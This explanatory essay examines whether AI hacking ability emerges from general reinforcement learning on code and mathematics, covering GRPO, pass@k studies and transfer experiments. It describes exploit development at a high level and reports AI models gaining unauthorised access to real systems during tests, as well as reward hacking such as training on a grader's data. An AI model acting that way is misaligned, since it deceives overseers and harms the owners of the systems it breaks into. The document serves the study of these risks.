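# Do dangerous AI skills arise as a by-product of general training on code and reasoning?

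## What the question is and what would answer it

Large language models are programs that produce text and, increasingly, carry out work on a computer. Much of their training is in programming and mathematics, where another program can check the answers. Some of the resulting skills are also useful for hacking. For example, a model that can trace a fault through a large piece of software may also be able to find faults that an intruder could exploit. If hacking ability needs its own training, a developer can keep it out of a model by omitting that training, but this won't be enough if the ability arises as a by-product of ordinary training.

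A case from July 2026 shows the difficulty. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally avoided training the new model on "cyber tasks" (computer security tasks), as it had with the previous version, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 still improved substantially at these tasks. It came close to Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model for security work, at finding flaws in software, but stayed well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic attributed the improvement to the model becoming more capable in general.

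That explanation is an inference. Anthropic says in its technical report, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, that whatever security skill the model has "likely" comes from general improvement. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not disclosed the model's size, architecture, training data or training methods, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

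### Where a model's skills come from

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, classes this as a kind of imitation, since it pushes the model towards patterns in text written mostly by humans. Post-training then makes the model useful, and a large part of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem. Each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the approaches that scored well more likely.

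The score can come from a person's opinion, another model's opinion, or a program that tests whether the attempt succeeded. Training with such a program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A training environment consists of the problem, the computer and tools the model may use on it, and the scoring program. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research institute Epoch AI, give a typical example. The model receives a snapshot of a software project with some failing tests, along with an operating system and the means to edit and run code. The model must fix the fault, and the scoring program then reruns the tests. In another environment, which imitates a spreadsheet application, the model must produce a table of revenue by region, which is compared with a reference solution.

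Mathematics and code came first in this kind of training, mostly for practical reasons. A mathematics problem with a known answer needs hardly any environment. Software projects often come with tests, and there is a large market for models that program well. Barber and Denain found that coding remained a major source of demand, while tasks from office work were growing fast. One interviewee thought that mathematics might be shrinking.

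In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes this observation. He claims that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily one can check the result, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He lists five properties that make a task easy to check: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks real quality, and the score can rank better solutions above worse ones. AI should therefore master tasks with these properties first. Wei calls the claim a law, which overstates the evidence. Part of his support is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, but he also notes that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular, so the record contains few hard-to-check tasks on which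 the claim could have failed.

A more important limit here is that Wei's claim covers only the tasks a developer trains on. It gives good reason to expect that a model would learn hacking quickly if trained to hack, but it doesn't cover whether practice at repairing software makes a model better at breaking it. That would be transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another, and it needs separate evidence.

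A dangerous skill has three possible sources. The first is pretraining text. Anthropic describes Opus 5's pretraining data as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. The public web contains security textbooks, bug reports, accounts of old attacks and working attack code, and a model learns some of this material by being trained to predict it. The second source is general training, which is practice at programming, mathematics or office work, with no task chosen to build hacking skill. The third is targeted training, which is practice at the sensitive skill itself, for instance in an environment where the model is rewarded for breaking into a program. A developer that abstains gives up targeted training but leaves the other two sources unchanged.

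These categories overlap. Some of the bugs in an ordinary bug-fixing environment are security flaws, whether or not anyone chose them for that reason. Synthetic data could pass on security skills if the model that wrote it had practised security tasks. Developers' statements also vary in strength. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the April 2026 model to have its hacking abilities, and attributes them to better coding, reasoning and autonomy. A developer could truthfully say this even if the model had encountered a fair number of security tasks in training. Anthropic makes a stronger claim about Opus 5, saying that it intentionally avoided such tasks.

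Even if a model improves at a skill after general training, that training may not have taught it the skill. Reinforcement learning can also bring out an ability the model had already acquired from text but seldom used. The result may look the same to someone worried about misuse, but the difference matters to someone deciding what to leave out of training, because knowledge the model acquired from text would have to be removed by filtering that text.

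### Ability and willingness

The question is about what a model can do. Developers measure this separately from what the model is inclined to do and what they let it do for customers. When Anthropic tested the hacking ability of Opus 5, it switched off the safeguards that would normally block such work, and its report covered the model's behaviour and motives in a separate part. Ability and willingness can change independently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, Claude Opus 5.5, reports that in one set of tests, run without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. This result measures willingness and doesn't show whether the model's help was expert or useless.

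The same distinction between capability and inclination applies to a set of accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four occasions when its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Their success in getting into those systems is evidence of capability, while whether they should have noticed and stopped is a question about inclination. A model with excellent judgement might be just as able to break in.

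### Hacking as three skills

Hacking covers several kinds of work, and a model may be good at one and poor at another. Vulnerability discovery means finding a flaw that an attacker could use. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice of a video frame each block of pixels belongs to, and it uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary video has only a few slices per frame, but an attacker can construct a frame with 65,536, one of which has the reserved number. The program then mistakes an empty position for a neighbouring block and writes outside the memory set aside for the frame's table. Finding this flaw requires reading code patiently and thinking of a case the programmer missed, and most debugging consists of the same work.

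Exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write only a few stray bytes, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. A full exploit usually has to achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target, despite defences designed to prevent this. Mythos Preview wrote such an exploit for a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system's file-sharing server. The attack chained twenty fragments of the target's own code, split the chain across several network packets, and gave an outsider complete control of the machine. Very little everyday programming resembles this kind of work. Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, could find flaws in the Firefox browser but almost never managed to exploit them, so progress in discovery is poor evidence of progress in exploitation.

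Running an attack across a network is different again, and may not require a new flaw or a new exploit. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests this skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model can safely attempt an attack in many steps. In a contribution reproduced in Anthropic's Opus 5 system card, the institute explains that its ranges contain common real-world weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. The attacker has to link a series of these to reach a set goal, such as stealing data or disrupting equipment. Models fail at this when they lose track of what they have done, take a wrong branch, or follow a plan that leads to a dead end. Long software engineering tasks go wrong for much the same reasons, so one might expect general training to help here even if it did little for exploit development.

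A program can check success at all three. Standard tools can detect whether an input has corrupted a program's memory. In ExploitBench, a test of exploit development that Anthropic describes, software verifies how far each attack has got, and a cyber range has a defined end. Hacking therefore has most of the properties that Wei says make a task easy to train. Barber and Denain add that the same environment can be used to test a model or to train it. A company with a good set of hacking tests already has much of what it would need for targeted training, so if it abstains from that training, it does so by choice.

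### The two questions

Discussions of cases like Opus 5 tend to confuse two questions. The first is whether the skill would have appeared without targeted training. The second is how much weaker the skill would be at a given date, or how much later it would reach a given level, if a developer did no such training.

Some notation helps separate the two questions. S(G, T) is a model's skill at, say, exploit development after an amount G of general training and an amount T of targeted training, with pretraining held fixed. The causal question is whether S(G, 0) reaches some level L that warrants concern. A full answer also needs S(0, 0), the model's skill after pretraining alone, because only the difference between S(G, 0) and S(0, 0) is due to general training. The second question is about the gap S(G, T) − S(G, 0). This gap can be expressed as a delay, which is the time the developer takes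 to increase general training from G to the larger amount G′ at which S(G′, 0) equals S(G, T).

A skill can be a by-product of general training even if abstaining from targeted training delays it. Suppose, with invented dates, that a model would reach level L in January with targeted training and in September with general training alone. General training still produces the skill, but abstaining delays it by eight months. If general training alone gets there in February, the delay is one month. Anthropic's statement about Opus 5 bears mainly on the causal question of whether general training produces the skill. The company says it kept cyber tasks out of the training of both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. By that account, the improvement between them occurred without targeted training, but it cannot show how much higher Opus 5 would have scored with it.

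### The experiment that would settle it

The ideal test would start with two copies of one pretrained model. Both would receive the same general training, but one would also receive security tasks, while the other would receive an equal amount of extra non-security practice to control for the amount of training. Testers would then measure how well each copy finds vulnerabilities, exploits them and attacks networks, scoring each skill separately. They would use problems neither copy had seen, turn safeguards off, and give both copies the same tools and time. A third copy, tested without any further training, would show which skills came from pretraining. Repeating the measurements during general training would show how much later the copy without security tasks reaches a given skill level. The copies would share the cost of pretraining, but reinforcement learning at this scale is itself expensive.

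No developer appears to have published such a comparison using a model that was among the strongest of its day, though companies may well have run something like it privately.

The public comparisons fall short. Opus 5 and Mythos 5, for example, differ in more than their exposure to security tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) attributes part of the gap between them to the lack of cyber training but suspects that model size is also key. Anthropic has not disclosed the models' sizes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each cause contributes. Later documents have not helped. Mowshowitz read the system card for a subsequent model and reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company's summary of how it trains had not meaningfully changed.

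Google has come closer to a comparison that would answer the question. In July 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) presented a model for finding, validating and patching software flaws, which can naturally be compared with the general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026), the specialised model did better than the general one in Google's own evaluations. It found 55 confirmed problems in Chrome's JavaScript engine, including ten that both Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 had missed. But the article does not describe how the training of the two Gemini models differed, so the result cannot separate the effect of security tasks from that of any other change. In September, Google released another such pair, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which also differ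 in their safeguards. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* (2026) notes that the Cyber version's safeguards are more permissive, so in a test with those safeguards on it could score higher merely because it refuses less.

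## How training on checkable code and maths builds skills that hacking also needs

When a model practises on tasks that a program can check, the program often reports only whether each attempt succeeded, without scoring the individual steps. The training procedure uses these results to adjust the model's weights. How it does so helps explain why practice at repairing software might improve other skills too.

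### One training step

A common procedure is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls GRPO the de facto algorithm for RLVR. Developers that keep their methods private may use something else, but any method that learns from scored attempts has to work in a similar way.

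Suppose the task is to repair a program that crashes when it opens a certain file. The model makes eight separate attempts. In each one it reads some code, perhaps runs the program, and edits a few lines. The scoring program then runs the project's tests. Two attempts pass and receive a reward of 1, while the other six fail and receive 0. The procedure next computes an "advantage" for each attempt, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

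advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing attempt has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the result depends on the group size and on the convention for the standard deviation. Software that divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54.

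The procedure then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the two passing attempts more probable in the same context, and those in the six failures less probable. A larger advantage leads to a larger adjustment. To limit how far a single step can move the model, GRPO ignores further gains once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction, and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, typically needs a second model of similar size to estimate an attempt's expected score. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computation. The DeepSeek team sampled 64 attempts per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

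The strength of the push depends on how many attempts pass:

| Attempts that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

Training reinforces a correct attempt most strongly when it is the only correct one among the model's attempts at a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this effect of dividing by the standard deviation as a bias. Some researchers would drop the division, but the model would then learn less from hard questions that it only occasionally gets right.

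If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the task. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that every reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Likewise, a model trained specifically on hacking couldn't learn exploit development from pass-or-fail scores alone if it never produced a working exploit. It would first need easier tasks, partial credit or worked examples.

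Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. If a passing attempt began by running the program under a debugger, training makes that move slightly more likely, along with any useless moves in the attempt. Over many thousands of tasks, useless moves should appear about as often in failures as in successes, so the increases and decreases in their likelihood roughly cancel. Moves that help with many different tasks keep becoming more likely. This training should therefore strengthen general habits of investigation as well as knowledge of specific fixes.

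### Repairing and attacking the same bug

A hypothetical photo viewer displays captions stored inside image files. Each file records the length of its caption, and the viewer sets aside that much memory. Another part of the viewer, written years later, ignores the recorded length and copies the caption until it reaches an end marker. If the caption is longer than the recorded length, the extra text overwrites whatever is next in memory, which usually crashes the viewer.

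The repairer starts with a complaint that the viewer crashed on a photo. They read code they may never have seen and trace the caption from the file to the screen. They suspect the step that copies the caption, so they make a small image with an overlong caption and confirm that it causes the crash. They use a debugger, which pauses a program and displays its memory, to find where the damage occurs.

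An attacker does nearly all of this too. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview typically looks for flaws by reading the code, forming a hypothesis, running the program to test it, adding debugging code where that helps, and repeating the process. The main difference at this stage is that the attacker has no complaint to start from and must decide where to look. In Carlini and colleagues' set-up, the model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. It gave high ratings to code that handles data from the internet or checks users' identities, much as an experienced code reviewer would.

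The repairer's and attacker's work largely stops overlapping once both can reproduce the crash. The repairer makes the copying code respect the stated length, adds the bad image to the test suite, and checks that the viewer still works. The attacker has to turn the crash into reliable control by working out what the extra text overwrites, arranging for it to overwrite something useful, and getting the same result on machines they can't inspect. Modern systems defend against this by placing parts of a program at unpredictable addresses or by preventing data from being run as instructions. A single flaw often isn't enough to get past these defences, so the attacker may have to find and combine several.

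Ordinary programming tasks use some of the skills this further work needs, such as knowing how a compiler lays out memory or keeping a long plan in order. But a model can pass a test suite for a repaired caption reader without ever having to take control of the broken one. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless write that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. For that to happen, some skill would have to carry over to the steps that only exploitation requires.

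### Routes by which skill could carry over

The most direct way for training on code to improve hacking is through skills that both use. If practice at fixing code makes a model better at reading code, tracing data and debugging, it should help with any task that uses those skills. The gains should be large in finding vulnerabilities and smaller in developing exploits. They should also vary across types of software, because a model that has practised mostly on web applications has had little practice with the memory of an operating system.

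But a model may have all the components of a skill without being able to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often exceeded 69% accuracy on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that required two of the skills together. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, found a similar gap using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and invented biographies. Combined questions required the model both to recall facts stored in its weights and to use new facts supplied in the prompt. For instance, the prompt might name a company's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall the editor's business partner and the partner's occupation.

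The model learned both components through supervised training, in which a model imitates worked answers, but it reached only 35% accuracy on combined questions of a familiar form. Training it to imitate combined answers raised this to 90%, but accuracy fell to 18% when the questions involved unfamiliar relations. Reinforcement learning on combined questions produced a skill that also worked on unfamiliar ones, but only in models that had already learned both components. This reinforcement learning used the combined task itself, which matters for a developer that abstains. Cheng and colleagues did not show that the combination appears when a model practises only the parts.

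Practice at combining skills seems to help models combine them in new ways. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on problems made of two linked parts raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three-part problems from 58% to 78%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle reused smaller steps in arrangements they had not practised, though some arrangements stayed fragile. *Select and Improve* (2026) found improvement only in models that had seen worked examples with two parts. Those models went on to solve problems with three to five parts, while models that had seen only the separate parts did not improve.

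A realistic bug-fixing task combines reading, tracing, testing and editing code. This gives a model practice at most of the sequence of steps needed to find vulnerabilities, but not at the sequence needed to develop exploits.

A second route is persistence. Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, can fail long tasks because of one bad step. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and an error at any of them ends it. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the attack about once in 1,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time, without learning any new kind of step. If general training works mainly through persistence, the largest gains should appear on cyber ranges and other long tasks, and scores on equally long tasks outside security should also rise. Scores on short exploit puzzles that depend on one unfamiliar idea should rise much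 less.

The habit of checking one's own work could also carry over to hacking. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026), DeepSeek's R1 model developed habits of verification and reflection under RLVR, although the scoring program scored only the format and the final answer. In security work, a model with these habits would report fewer imaginary flaws and abandon more dead ends. The benefit should be greatest where the model can test its ideas, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes, and small where it gets no feedback. However, several studies trace this reflective behaviour to the pretrained model. If they are right, RLVR makes the habit more frequent rather than creating it.

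That points to another route, elicitation, in which general training brings out security knowledge the model already absorbed from text. The model could get better at recalling that knowledge and applying it to the code it is given, which resembles the combined task in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. If this is the main route, the pretrained model should already succeed at some hacking tasks when given many attempts.

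Models sometimes earn a reward without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. In *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*, the blogger uberdavid makes the more speculative argument that exploiting flawed training environments in this way trains a model to look for flaws in general. Two of the post's examples come from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview. In one, the model had to speed up a computation, and it moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed portion. In the other, it found the data that the grader would use to test its forecasts and trained its forecasting program on that data. In both cases, the model found an assumption the designers had made and broke it, as an attacker would.

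Nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis. The post describes it as informed speculation and notes that Anthropic has not confirmed how it trained the model. The examples also fit the opposite explanation, that a model already good at finding flaws will find them in its training tasks too. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with exploitable scoring programs and the other with repaired ones. If the hypothesis is right, the first copy should later find more flaws in ordinary software, while an equal result would count against it.

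### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

Researchers have studied elicitation mostly in mathematics and programming, by giving models many attempts at each problem. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Researchers sample n attempts, count the c successes, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

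A hypothetical example shows why large values of k matter. A pretrained model solves each of 100 problems on 2% of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves 90 of them on half its attempts and never solves the other ten. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), its average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the pretrained model would solve about 99 of the problems and the trained one only 90. Training has made the model far more useful but reduced the number of problems it can solve at all.

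Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RLVR, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models (the versions before RLVR) overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

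In mathematics, a model can reach the right answer by a lucky guess, especially over many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set, the base model solved 25 of these problems and produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. Programming gives a stronger check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. The pattern there was much the same, though the starting models had already had some post-training. *DeepSeekMath* had reported an early sign of the effect in 2024, finding that GRPO made a model's most frequent answer correct more often but did not improve its pass@k.

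Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes models produce good solutions more often but doesn't teach them fundamentally new reasoning. Part of their evidence is that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they made this comparison on only two problems. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

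ProRL (2025), a training method from Liu and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to show otherwise. They argue that base models catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning mainly in subjects where the base models were already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can add more in other subjects. They ran GRPO for much longer than usual on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used several measures to keep it exploring, such as periodically resetting the reference copy that limits its drift.

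In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) later tested ProRL's released models on about 3,400 questions, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each. The second ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which gives ProRL's argument some support. On a few kinds of puzzle, the first ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a hard graph-colouring task, however, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

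The starting model in this comparison had learned from the written solutions of DeepSeek's R1, so the skills it showed over thousands of attempts could have come from R1's reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues' results therefore show that ProRL's training added little to the range of solvable questions, but they can't show that the skills came from pretraining.

Later experiments suggest that both the training recipe and the kind of task matter. Cai and colleagues tested five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while their own method raised it by 9.8 points over the starting models. In each of three rounds, their method identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, gave the model worked solutions to about twenty of them, and then continued reinforcement learning. The results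 suggest that a small number of examples can help a model learn to solve problems on which reinforcement learning alone would make no progress. They don't show that a model can find the missing solutions by itself, because a stronger teacher supplied them.

Tool use may also be different. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied both the number of attempts and the number of times a model could search a small collection of documents. Some questions required two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts and up to five searches in each, the pretrained and instruction-tuned starting model solved 77 of 100 such questions. After reinforcement learning, it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. A copy trained to imitate expert searches on the same training questions solved only 73. The gap between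 the starting model and the reinforcement-learning version widened as the number of attempts grew, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues saw.

A net gain of four questions is small, and 64 attempts are few by the standards of this debate. A model that solves a question 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so the starting model may already have been able to solve some of the five new questions. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the trained model improved because it more often chose strategies the starting model already had, and made better use of what it found. This is plausible because a model that becomes more reliable at each step can complete long tasks that it previously finished too rarely for anyone to notice.

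On this evidence, ordinary RLVR in mathematics and code mostly makes models reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. Wu and colleagues' gains show that it can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. The studies cover models of at most 32 billion parameters, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. Companies with the most capable models may have trained them well past the range that published comparisons cover.

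Greater reliability may be enough to make a dangerous skill a concern, even if the starting model could already succeed eventually. An intruder on a live network can't make a thousand attempts, because an early failure may raise an alarm. ProRL raised first-attempt success in graph colouring from 12% to 96%. A similar rise in hacking would turn an unreliable attack tool into one that works nearly every time.

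Someone searching for flaws on their own computer can make many attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the OpenBSD operating system for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. Automatic checks for memory errors also rule out most false alarms, and all 112 such bugs that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox were genuine. For this kind of work, pass@1000 may describe the danger better than pass@1, and a pretrained model that rarely succeeds could already be useful to an attacker.

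If Yue and colleagues are broadly right, the limits of a model's hacking ability depend heavily on what it learned before reinforcement learning. Skipping targeted training would then mainly leave the model less reliable at hacking tasks it can already sometimes do. Anyone with access to its weights might add that reliability with a modest amount of training, whereas filtering the pretraining text would affect the limits themselves. Developers could also get an early warning of hacking ability by giving a pretrained model many attempts at security tasks before the expensive stages of training begin.

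That warning would be less dependable if, as ProRL claims, long reinforcement learning can add abilities the starting model lacked. Developers would have to test for hacking skill throughout training. They could then avoid creating exploit skills by leaving out exploit tasks, provided the new abilities stay close to the practised tasks. If the abilities spread widely, enough general training might produce exploit skills anyway.

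Pass@k studies mostly test models on the subjects they have just practised, so they can't settle how far the skills spread. Zhai and colleagues did include a set of mathematics problems that played no part in the training, and practice at searching documents left the number solved unchanged, at 84 of 100. Evidence that mathematics training brings out mathematics a model already knew doesn't show that it also brings out what the model knows about exploits.

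## Experiments on whether training in one domain improves another

Researchers study how far skills spread by training an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) in one domain and testing it in others. A domain is a subject or type of task, such as mathematics or questions about tables. Most of these studies train on mathematics or code and don't test security skills, but they can still show which kinds of skill tend to improve without direct training.

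### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, on the same set of questions, all of them mathematical. One copy was trained with GRPO, with a reward for each correct final answer. The other learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, excluding any with a wrong final answer. The table gives both copies' accuracy, in per cent, on six of the twelve tests.

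| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

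Reinforcement learning and imitation worked almost equally well for competition mathematics. But programming scores rose by about 11 percentage points after reinforcement learning and fell by about 8 after imitation. The copy trained by imitation also became much worse at following instructions.

Some of these gains may have little to do with reasoning. The starting model had only been pretrained, so it may often have known an answer but failed to give it in the expected form. Its planning score rose from 10.7% to more than 65% under both methods, which seems to reflect learning that form more than learning to plan.

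That jump also distorts the summary measure that Huan and colleagues use to compare models. Their transferability index is

index = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests / average relative gain on mathematics tests)

The reinforcement-learning copy has an index of +79.6 for reasoning outside mathematics, mostly because its relative gain on the planning test exceeds 500%. A second imitating copy has an index of +741.5 because the formula divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small for this copy. The individual scores are therefore a better guide than the index.

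The methods probably give different results because reinforcement learning works on the model's own attempts, so it mostly adjusts how often the model does things it already does. Imitation makes everything the teacher wrote more likely, including habits of style that don't help with the task. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities less than imitation did, and that the largest changes were to connecting words such as "But" and "So". Their measurements of the model's internal activity fit this explanation less well. On tests that need little reasoning, the activity shifted about as far under reinforcement learning (36.9 on their scale) as under imitation (38.2), although only imitation caused large losses in accuracy.

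Other work supports the link between mathematics and code. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone significantly improved programming, even in models that had already learned from worked solutions. *SWE-RL* (2025) reports that a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, which practised only fixing reported software problems, also improved at mathematics, reasoning about code and general language understanding.

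### Domains that need their own training

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation. In a simulation task, the model reads code and must predict its output, or an input that would produce a given output, without running the code. For each domain, the researchers trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 examples. They then tested the copies on 13 tasks from all six domains.

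Models got better at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained on other domains. They improved little at logic, simulation and table tasks unless the training included them. The results were much the same at both model sizes. The researchers suggest that mathematics, code and science appear often in pretraining text, so almost any reinforcement learning can bring out what the model already knows, while the other three domains are rarer and the model has to learn more of them from scratch.

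Difficulty could explain part of the same pattern. Within mathematics, training in other domains raised scores on the easier MATH500 test much more than scores on AIME 2024. Tests with the lowest starting scores, including one of the simulation tests, showed almost no improvement after training in other domains. Since the rarer domains also contained the hardest tests, the experiment can't fully separate rarity from difficulty.

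The difficulty of the training questions mattered too. When the researchers kept mostly hard mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.7% on AIME, compared with 15.8% when they used the full range. But it scored 73.1% instead of 82.3% on HumanEval, an easy programming test. Making mathematics training harder could therefore weaken its transfer to other skills.

The simulation result is especially relevant to hacking because finding a vulnerability often requires predicting what a program will do with an input its author never expected. Simulation tasks exercise a simple form of that skill, and practice at writing code that passes tests did little to improve it. However, a hacking agent can usually run the program and see what happens, so it depends less on prediction than these models did.

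### Transfer to law, finance and medicine

Reinforcement learning seems to help less with subjects that depend on specialised knowledge. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 open models before and after their developers applied reinforcement learning. The 16 tests covered mathematics, code and knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes medicine, law and finance. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere.

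Individual models varied widely around these averages. The 7-billion-parameter version of one model, Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder, gained 30 points in its training domain and lost 23 points outside it. The 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points in its training domain and 24 outside it. The 18 models came from different developers with different training methods and data, so the survey can't show what caused any particular gain or loss.

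In a controlled comparison, Hu and colleagues took three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek R1's written solutions and trained each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on mathematics improved code, and training on code improved mathematics to a lesser extent, but both copies became worse at knowledge-intensive tests. Training on knowledge-intensive questions improved mathematics but lowered scores on other knowledge-intensive questions. Hu and colleagues argue that knowledge-intensive subjects have too little in common for practice at one to help with another.

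Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. This time the average score outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain. They count this as confirmation that transfer is weak, because mathematics again improved by about five points more than everything else. But someone worried about misuse needs to know whether unpractised skills improve at all, and on average they did with this model but not with the first.

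The findings are closer to those of Huan and colleagues than they first appear. The copy of the model that Huan and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning gained 15 points on graduate-level science questions but less than 3 on medical ones.

### Long tasks with tools

The experiments described so far used questions that a model can answer in one reply. Hacking usually takes many steps, so studies of agents come closer to it. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents performed better in unfamiliar environments after training in ones that gave them a lot of information and required long plans. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, gave the agent about 3,100 characters of information at a time and took 44 steps. It prepared agents for other environments better than ALFWorld, which simulates household chores and ranked last of the four. Resemblance to real life didn't predict transfer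 in this comparison, but four environments are too few to establish a rule.

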